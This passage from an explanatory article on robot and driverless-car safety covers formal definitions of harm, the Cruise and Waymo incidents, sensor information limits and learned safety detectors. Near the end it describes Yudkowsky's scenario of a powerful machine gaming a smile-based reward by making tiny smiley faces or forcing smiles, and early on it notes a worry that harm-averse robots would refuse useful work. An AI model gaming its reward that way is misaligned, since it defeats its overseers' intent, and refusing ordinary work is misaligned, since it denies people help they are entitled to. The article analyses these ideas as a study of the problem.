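Both constraints use the state of the world at the time of the order as their baseline. This makes sense because Weld and Etzioni assume that the program has complete information about the initial state, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world, so the program must have caused any difference from the baseline. In a real kitchen, the cook might cut herself while the robot was stirring soup, and a detector that compared only the states before and after would attribute the injury to the robot. Weld and Etzioni also had no satisfactory way to handle harm through inaction. They warned that a robot with a duty to prevent harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

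Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing. They imagine two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, the first treatment cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. The second cures 80 and kills 20. Each treatment leaves 80 patients alive, so records of who survived cannot separate them. But half of the 20 people killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. Their definition captures this difference:

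harm = average of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. The agent maximises well-being minus λ times harm. This looks like the kitchen robot's reward with its violation penalty, but computing the harm term requires a causal model of what would have happened under the default action.

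Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be done without such a model. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, such as a penalty for observed injuries. Under fairly mild conditions, the way actions lead to outcomes can change in a way that makes a policy that scores best on that objective needlessly harmful, even after retraining. The theorem does not estimate how often a robot would meet such a change.

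Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, we compare the treatment with itself and find no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one.

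They also use a more elaborate test of causation, because asking "would it have happened anyway?" gives the wrong answer when a second threat would have caused the same harm. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, yet the heart attack harmed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, then ask whether he would have lived without the heart attack.

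The default level depends on what people normally expect, not only on the causal structure. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in a country where tips are expected, such as the United States, but merely fails to benefit him in a country where they are not, even though the causal structure is the same in both. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions and is computable only in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect practical models to be small. Bradley would replace the concept of harm with better-behaved ones.

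The dispute is unresolved, but a robot designer faces much the same task under either definition. Someone must supply a causal model of the kitchen and decide what the cook was entitled to expect, because sensor readings provide neither.

### What explicit rules are good for

Other people can find mistakes in a written rule much more easily than they could among a trained network's million adjustable numbers. Neufeld and colleagues showed with a few lines of algebra that no reward size would fix the merchant's behaviour. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger describe a similar correction in research on robot injuries. In 2004, two papers first applied the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car-crash testing, to robot impacts, but they used the head's acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so this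 mistake inflates a score about 300 times. Later papers corrected it from 2007 onwards.

Writing a rule out also shows people where they disagree. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or hitting the vehicle, and under that model the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. Adding this third option changes the verdict to what the paper calls strict harm. The remaining disagreement is about whether Bob could really have avoided the crash, which the formal model doesn't settle.

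In narrow settings, a planner can also be proved to follow an explicit rule. Weld and Etzioni's planner checks every proposed action against every dont-disturb constraint. If a user asks it to free up disk space, and the only way is to delete a file with no backup, it must back the file up first or refuse. Given complete information and predictable actions, its plans never break a constraint. A designer who instead gives the rule in plain words to a vision-language model doesn't have to define predicates, but loses this kind of guarantee.

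Engineers can sometimes narrow the setting. If they put an industrial arm inside a fence, the rule can be "whenever the gate is open, the motors are off". A switch detects whether the gate is open, and an engineer can check all four combinations of gate and motor states by hand. The rule still misses a person who was already inside when the gate closed.

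## How have driverless cars mislabelled their situation?

Driverless cars work on city streets, which engineers can't fence off as they can an industrial arm. A car's software has to turn the output of its cameras, its lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and its other sensors into categories such as "pedestrian", "side impact" or "school bus with flashing lights". The car uses these labels to choose its next manoeuvre, not as training rewards, and none of the cases below involves a robot learning to exploit its detector. But the cases show how software gets from many sensors to one category under real conditions. Two companies, Cruise and Waymo, have had to explain to US regulators how that step, or a later one, went wrong.

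### Cruise: a frontal impact labelled "side"

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, examined what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and its public report omits much technical detail as confidential.

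At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. Ahead of them, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. She was on its bonnet and then its roof for 1.7 seconds before it threw her back into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

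The Cruise car's labels were right until the Nissan hit her. Its software had detected her more than half a minute earlier, classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her across the road. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, and did not consider what a collision in the next lane might lead to. Exponent counts this as a contributing factor, though it doubts that the car could have avoided hitting her. To do so, the software would have had to request braking no later than the moment she landed. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

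As she tumbled, the software classified her only intermittently, and its last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the impact. But it could brake for an object without identifying it. It still detected something in the space ahead, and with a quarter of a second left it began to brake and steer right. The car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

After the impact, the software could order an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", which first moves the car away from traffic. The choice depended on the estimated severity of the collision, which depended partly on the type of object and where it had struck the car.

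The collision software had one class for motor vehicles and other large objects, and another for *vulnerable road users*, meaning people outside vehicles. It put unclassified objects in the second class, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not change the response in this case.

The software got the location of the impact wrong. To classify an impact as front, rear, left or right, it used the object's tracked position just before contact. Lidar supplied the detections for that track, and at that moment only the woman's leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in its view. The detections were inconsistent, and the track did not match her real position. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact, which called for the milder response.

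The car braked to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with her underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

The table sets out the data that bear on the car's response, and what the car did.

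| Source of data | What it contained | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | One raised leg, just before impact | Placed the woman at its side |
| Stored map | A wrong label for the edge of the lane | Rejected the place where it had stopped |
| Left wide-angle camera | Her feet and lower legs, from impact to the final stop | Detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them |
| Anti-lock brakes | An event as the left front wheel ran over her, 0.23 seconds after impact | Went on to pull over |
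| Traction control | An event as her body resisted the car's motion, at 3.8 seconds | Kept moving |
| Wheel-speed sensors | The left rear wheel turning out of step with the others | Entered a "degraded state" at 5.8 seconds and began an immediate stop |

Exponent calls the side-impact label the root cause of the dragging, and the map error a contributing factor. The car finally stopped because a mismatch between its wheels put it in a "degraded state", Cruise's label for a car with one or more lasting failures. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, and its software had not classified the person underneath at any point after contact.

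Exponent found no evidence of a sensor, hardware or software fault that could have contributed. An extra camera might not have helped either, because one camera already had the woman's legs in view and the software did not use them. The public report does not list the signals that triggered the collision detector, so outside readers cannot tell whether the anti-lock event could have corrected the label.

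Exponent believed that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Neither that driver nor a car programmed to stay put after contact with any vulnerable road user would have needed to label the impact "front" or "side". But such a car would also stop in traffic each time it brushed someone's shopping bag.

People at Cruise also got the events wrong at first, because their initial 14-second video did not show the car moving off again. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that said the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from other data that this was false, and told colleagues at 3:45. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, had been ready since 2:14, but nobody received notice of it until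 6:28.

### Waymo: stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars have repeatedly stopped and then driven on too soon. This would violate the part of the earlier pedestrian-crossing formula that requires a stopped car to stay stopped.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a television station showed one such incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), reports that on 22 September the car, with no safety operator inside, approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. The car stopped, then steered around the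 front of the bus, passing near the students, and drove along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm.

School districts had counted more cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. The district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 since the start of the school year. A letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that in one of the Austin cases, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

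Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It explained the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer completes. The software included features to stop the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo then changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, in a version dated 20 August that was in wide use by mid-September. With this version, a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the change.

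On this account, the software had correctly identified the bus, because the car was already yielding to it. A stationary bus may be waiting for children or for the car in front of it to move, and the software sometimes predicted the second and acted on that prediction even though the red lights were still flashing. The fix gave staying put for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of the way. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November, together with other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

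This explanation comes from Waymo itself and covers only software from 20 August onwards. The six Atlanta cases go back to May, so it may not explain the earliest of them.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Citations are an incomplete record of violations. In the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and it produced no citation. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras mounted on the buses, which record passing vehicles regardless of how the vehicles' software labels the situation.

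In December Waymo's chief safety officer told the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Waymo also declined to suspend its service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January the Austin district had counted 23 cases, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the cases had continued after the update.

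### A wrong answer from a person

One of the later Austin cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a clear, dry morning eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still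 extended. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The correct answer was "Yes". The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant that the worker doubted either one. NTSB does not give a reason for the answer, describe the images the worker had, or say what label, if any, the car's software had assigned before asking.

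Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. A robot car could therefore pass school buses less often than people do, as Waymo claims, and still break the law regularly. A violation detector should label each of those six vehicles 1.

A mistake at any of several steps can lead a car to pass a bus in the same way, and a video may not show which step went wrong.

| Type of mistake | What it would mean at a school bus | Evidence from the Waymo cases |
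|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Treating the vehicle as an ordinary bus, or its signals as off | The remote worker's "No" on 12 January |
| Wrong prediction | Expecting the bus to move once the car is out of its way | Waymo's change to how its software predicted other road users |
| Wrong plan | Ranking "do not block the bus" above "stay stopped" | The order of priorities that the recall changed |

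Each mistake needs a different fix. More labelled pictures of school buses would help if the software failed to recognise them, but not if the car recognised the bus and drove on to let it through. Changing the priorities would not have helped on 12 January if the software took the worker's "No" to mean there was no bus to stop for.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It replaced the investigation from the year before. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

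Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were ten incidents in those two months and twenty in the following twelve. Two thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The real total is concealed in the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on it. Without that total and the number of school buses the cars met in each period, outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate fell. The absence of citations since March is weak evidence of improvement because, as in 2025, a car can pass a bus without getting one.

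Nobody disputes that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, or that they continued to do so after 17 November 2025. Waymo has reported that the August software caused some of the earlier cases. NHTSA's query, which is not a finding against Waymo, is meant to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later cases. When the NTSB published its account of the 12 January incident in March, it had not yet determined a probable cause.

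Later recalls concern other situations in which a car has to recognise that it must not proceed. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they drove into motorway construction zones. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes the stated cause, which was that the cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or failed to recognize the construction zone". The "and/or" leaves open whether the plan was wrong, the label was wrong, or both. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, one for entering closed motorway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

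## Can the sensors show that a violation occurred?

When the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, one of its cameras had her legs in view, so better software could have corrected the label. In other cases the readings don't contain enough information to show whether a violation occurred, so no software can determine it from them.

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to tilt an opaque bottle over a plate, and the rule is not to spill rice. The bottle is full half the time, and the robot needs a label before tilting it. Its only sensor is a colour camera, and a full bottle looks the same as an empty one.

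The bottle is full in state s and empty in state s′, and o(s) denotes the readings in state s. Since o(s) = o(s′), any detector V gives V(o(s)) = V(o(s′)). The correct labels are 1 and 0, so V is wrong in one of the two states. This holds whether V is a hand-written rule or a neural network of any size, trained on any amount of data.

The designer can only trade missed violations for false alarms, as with the hot handles that a robot without a thermal camera cannot detect. Random guessing doesn't reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a robot makes 100 pours, and the 50 from full bottles spill. A detector that returns 1 at random for a share q of the pours will, on average, miss 50 × (1 − q) spills and raise 50 × q false alarms, for a total of 50 errors whatever q is.

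The readings in the proof can include the whole history. If the camera recorded the cook filling the bottle, the two histories differ and a detector could use the difference. The robot could also lift the bottle first, since half a kilogram of rice adds about 5 newtons to the load on its joints.

But a longer history of sensor readings is not always enough. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a constructed system with two quantities. The safety monitor receives only the first, which stays constant. If the second starts at zero, it stays there and the system is always safe. If it starts at 0.01 and doubles every minute, it exceeds a safety margin of 1 in under seven minutes. The monitor receives the same signal in both cases, however long it waits. If the second quantity tends to settle instead of growing, a fixed safety margin can allow for it. For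 example, a robot that cannot measure a pan's temperature could wait twenty minutes after the pan leaves the hob before handing it to anyone.

### Heating wax and pouring rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when a real robot arm lacks the reading it needs. The paper distinguishes an *estimation gap*, in which the readings do not show whether a violation is happening now, from a *prediction gap*, in which the readings show a violation only after it has happened.

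The robot uses a *world model* with two learned parts. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers called the *latent state*, and a dynamics model predicts how each action will change that list. The robot can therefore simulate an action before taking it. A *failure classifier*, trained on labelled examples, gives each latent state a safety score, which is negative for violations. A safety filter uses the predicted scores to approve or replace the policy's actions.

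In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the rule was not to let the wax exceed 72°C. The policy always proposed leaving the pan where it was. Like the filter that Tabbara and colleagues built, this one judged each action by the worst point the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible afterwards:

value of an action = min(score now, value of the best next action)

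If the proposed action had a value of 0.3 or lower, the filter replaced it with the highest-valued action, which should have been to lift the pan.

The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 (85%) with the colour camera alone. The colour-only filter tended to intervene before the wax overheated, but it usually kept the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned what lifting does, and in one test on recorded data it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

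Kim and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that had to leave a hot area before it overheated. In the colour images, burn marks appeared only after the vehicle had left the area. A filter trained on those images stopped the vehicle inside the area, where it overheated but no burn marks appeared in the images. A filter that also had thermal images made the vehicle accelerate out of the area.

The second hardware experiment used an opaque bottle like the one above. The robot tilted it over a plate, and a spill of more than five grains of rice counted as a violation. The camera showed spilled rice but not the rice inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle and the filter switched off, the camera-only world model assigned a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A world model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this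 mistake once.

### Measuring what a sensor reveals

To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues calculate how much of the uncertainty about the label a sensor removes. If a share p of cases are violations, the uncertainty before any reading, called the *entropy*, is:

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

For a bottle that is full half the time, H is 1 bit, and the colour camera does not reduce it. If a touch sensor identifies both full and empty bottles correctly 90% of the time, p is either 0.9 or 0.1 after its reading, and the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits. The sensor has removed 0.531 bits, which is its *mutual information* with the label. Dividing by the original 1 bit gives a score of 0.531, where 0 means that the reading provides no information about the label and 1 means that it determines the label.

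The table shows these scores for the two experiments. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on violations and accuracy on harmless cases.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
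| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

For wax, if 13% of the images showed overheated wax, a detector that always returned 0 would match the colour camera's accuracy of 0.870 while removing none of the uncertainty. If overheated wax made up less than half of the test cases, the two accuracy figures together imply that the colour-camera detector caught only 25% to 38% of it.

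Kim and colleagues estimated the scores by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measuring how much uncertainty its predictions left. A better classifier might leave less uncertainty, so each estimate is a lower bound, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing from the images. The wax scores also come from little data, since only a tenth of the 40 recorded runs went into the final evaluation.

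A sensor's score applies only to the label used to calculate it. In the rice task, the labels recorded whether rice had already spilled. The camera could see spilled rice, so it scored 0.962, while touch scored 0.221. Before the spill, touch was the more useful sensor because it helped show whether the bottle was full. A designer who wants to prevent violations should calculate the score for the label "a violation is about to happen".

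Mutual information also limits how well any policy can perform. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, consider a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1. Let q be the best average reward the robot could earn without any sensor, and I the mutual information between its readings and the state. The best average reward with the sensor is at most the largest p for which:

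p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose the kitchen robot earns 1 for pouring from an empty bottle or holding a full one still, and 0 otherwise. Without a sensor, it can average at most 0.5. The colour camera provides no information, so the limit stays at 0.5. The touch sensor provides 0.531 bits, which raises the limit to 0.9, and the robot can reach this by always acting on the touch sensor's reading. More training or a larger network would not raise either limit.

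Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to tasks with many steps. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derives a tighter bound, using the fact that a good controller keeps the system within a narrow range, which limits how much information a sensor can add. Designers can use such bounds to reject a sensor before building the robot.

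The bound also shows when a sensor is unnecessary. If one action works in every state, q is already close to 1, and the robot can do well with almost no information.

### Working without the missing reading

Lifting the pan is such an action, because it prevents overheating whether the wax is at 60°C or 71°C. Kim and colleagues used this in their remedy for the estimation gap, training a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal images. After training, the robot no longer needed the thermal camera, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

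The training did not add temperature information to the colour images. The new encoder removed about 0.15 of the uncertainty about the label, no more than the original one. But the world model got better at predicting what would happen after each action, probably because it had learned from the thermal images that lifting cools the wax. The robot still had trouble telling when to lift. On the thermal camera's brightness scale, where 0.75 marked a violation, it intervened at an average of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208. With a thermal camera on board, the average was 0.695 and the standard deviation 0.073. Without the camera, the robot would often leave wax, or soup, underheated.

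For the prediction gap, they changed the filter's threshold instead of the world model. The method, *conformal calibration*, sets a threshold from observed failures:

1. Let the robot cause 50 spills with the filter off. For each one, record the highest spill probability that the world model predicted for the actions responsible.
2. Choose a target for the share of spill-causing actions that the filter may let through, in this case 12%.
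3. Sort the 50 probabilities and use the sixth lowest as the threshold. The filter blocks any action sequence whose predicted spill probability reaches it.

If the next spill comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to rank in any of the 51 places. The chance that it falls below the sixth lowest is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

The threshold was 0.24 for the world model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had assigned very low probabilities to several real spills. In the final tests, each robot spilled from 7 of 50 full bottles (14%), close to the target. The robot with touch poured from 30 of 50 empty bottles (60%), but the camera-only robot poured from only 9 (18%). Calibration had made the camera-only robot safer mainly by making it refuse most pours. Its rates for full and empty bottles were nearly equal, as the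 proof would suggest for a robot that cannot tell them apart.

The method also needs recorded failures. With n of them, the lowest threshold it can justify corresponds to a miss rate of 1/(n + 1). To limit missed burns to one in 1,000, the kitchen robot's designer would need records of at least 999 burns.

### When the encoder discards the evidence

A robot can also lack information that its sensors did pick up, because the encoder may drop it when compressing the readings. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a second encoder can recover what the first one dropped, but not what was never in the readings.

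The researchers tested this with a simulated ball moving through a maze that contained one block, which was visible in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They then calibrated three filters to miss about 2% of all hazards.

| Encoder used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed |
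|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model's own, with safety labels added to its training | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The first filter missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused but still met the 2% target, because the target is an average over all hazards. A kitchen detector calibrated to miss 2% of injuries could likewise miss a much larger share of burns.

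Mootz and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of safe actions a filter must refuse if it gives one answer for each group, or cell, of similar latent states and actions. To block every hazard in the data, such a filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. With the world model's own encoder, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44% to 46% with the separate encoder. The filters in the table refused far fewer safe actions because a trained classifier can separate cases within a cell. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

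### Failures recorded as successes

One sensor may show that a robot has failed when another does not. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied failures that a robot's own check had recorded as successes. A policy that learns by imitating the recorded successes will copy these failures too.

Bedi simulated a pair of robot arms on two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some runs failed. For each task, Bedi kept 500 runs that had passed the robot's check, which used only joint data. According to the simulator's exact object positions, 238 of the cube runs and 159 of the peg runs had failed. Bedi then trained one detector on the speeds of the arms' joints and another on the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image.

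| Task and evidence | Hidden failures caught | True successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, joint motion | 97% | 2.5% |
| Cube, image | 99% | 1.3% |
| Peg, joint motion | 65% | 18.6% |
| Peg, image | 94% | 1.0% |

Bedi warns that the joint-motion results are optimistic. In the cube task, one average that helped separate successes from failures was 0.8598 for successes and 0.8608 for failures. The simulated sensors had no noise, and a real robot's noise would hide such a small difference. In the peg task, the program controlling the arms had access to the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the joint motion contained clues that another controller might not produce. The image detector also had an advantage because it could find the object by its colour in clean, computer-generated pictures.

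However, motion data can reveal a failure before images do. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a robot's gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the scene looked normal until the spill became visible at 16.4 seconds. The paper's system gives a vision-language model selected images and a written description of how the arm and gripper moved. It placed the start of a failure within half a second of the correct time in 71% of cases, compared with 31% without the motion data and 24% without the images. When the system had to name the type of failure, its accuracy fell from 73% to 57% without the motion data and to 15% without the images. The system analyses complete recordings, so it could help label training data but could not stop a failure in progress.

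### Would more sensors solve the problem?

An extra sensor helps when its reading differs between a violation and a harmless event that the other sensors cannot tell apart. For example, in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), which studies robots pulling objects out of clutter, a policy without force sensing failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, while one with force sensing failed to do so 22 times. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that when several sensors measure the same quantity, software can also compare their readings to detect a noise spike or a missing signal.

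Each added yes/no sensor doubles the number of possible combinations of readings, and a detector has to learn which of its inputs matter. In *CONTACT* (2026), a study of robots taking objects apart, feeding two forms of touch data into one policy did not improve its results.

Sensors can also fail without anyone tampering with them. If each of ten sensors is independently out of order 1% of the time, at least one is out of order almost 10% of the time. The effect can be severe if the software relies on all of them. *CoTacWAM* (2026) reports that three policies using both touch and vision fell to 0% success at wiping a surface and grasping tofu when they lost their wrist camera. A fourth policy, trained partly with sensors missing, still succeeded in 70% of wiping runs and 75% of grasping runs, each ten percentage points lower than with every sensor working.

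A faulty sensor can be worse than a missing one if the software still relies on its readings. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a working one can give worse results than using the working one alone. It proposes estimating how reliable each sensor is and giving less weight to doubtful readings.

Backup sensors are less useful if the same event disables them all. Suppose the kitchen robot has two cameras, each unusable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are unusable at the same time 0.01% of the time. If half of each camera's failures come from steam that fogs both lenses, that rises to at least 0.5%, or 50 times as often. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark with ten kinds of sensor fault, disturbs only one sensor at a time and leaves shared failures to future work.

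Sometimes it is easier to change the kitchen than the robot. If the cook keeps rice in clear bottles, the robot can tell the full ones from the empty ones with its colour camera and doesn't need a touch sensor.

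## Why do learned detectors fail on new cases?

A detector trained on labelled examples may learn to detect something other than the violation its engineers had in mind, even when the sensors pick up everything it needs. It can work well until a case differs from the examples.

An early dispute about this problem concerned a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines and rewarding them when people were happy. The kitchen robot's reward has the same design, except that it subtracts points when its detector finds something bad.

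Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, objected that a very powerful machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) is a response to that reply. His argument has four steps:

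1. A picture does not contain its own label. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 bits, and there is no extra bit that marks it as a smile. The label comes from the concept the labeller is using.
2. Many concepts give the same labels on the training pictures and different labels elsewhere, like the detectors that fitted all seven staged combinations in the three-sensor kitchen.
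3. The learning method's built-in preferences determine which of these concepts the machine ends up with. More intelligence does not fix this. A clever machine can easily tell a smiley face from a human smile, but it may still put both in the class "smile".
4. The designer's own concept depends on values that affect the label only in unusual cases, which the training pictures may not include.

Yudkowsky illustrates the last step with Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal battle. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. Similarly, suppose the cook asks the kitchen robot to dig a splinter out of her thumb with a needle. The needle breaks her skin and draws blood, as it would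 in an accident. Most people would not call this a violation, because she asked for it and it helps her. But if none of the training examples involved consent, a detector cannot learn from them that consent matters.

Yudkowsky had already put much of this argument to Hibbard in an email discussion. Hibbard (2006) replied that it was inconsistent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human. He also argued that people largely agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand each other, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do, except in ambiguous cases where people themselves disagree. By then he had also dropped the idea of fixing the recogniser in advance and wanted the machine to keep learning. Yudkowsky objected that, in this newer version, "agreement"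 is another category the machine has to learn from examples, so it might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different cases. Hibbard's answer is strongest where people already agree, while Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where nobody has yet had to decide. Large models trained on human writing now make it possible to test Hibbard's answer. Yudkowsky also thought that a perfect smile detector would make a bad reward, since a powerful machine could force people's faces into smiles. This optimisation problem arises even if the detector has learned the right concept.

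Yudkowsky's essay includes a well-known story about an army's neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He warns that the story may not be true. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, concluded that it probably never happened.

### A jacket instead of an injury

Engineers can't injure cooks to collect examples, so suppose they film 500 staged injuries with an actor. A safety officer in a bright yellow jacket stands at the edge of the picture in each of these clips. The engineers also film 500 clips of ordinary cooking without a safety officer. A detector that reports a violation whenever a yellow jacket is in view gets all 1,000 clips right. It also gets any clips held back for testing right, because they come from the same filming. In a real kitchen with no safety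 officer, it will miss every injury.

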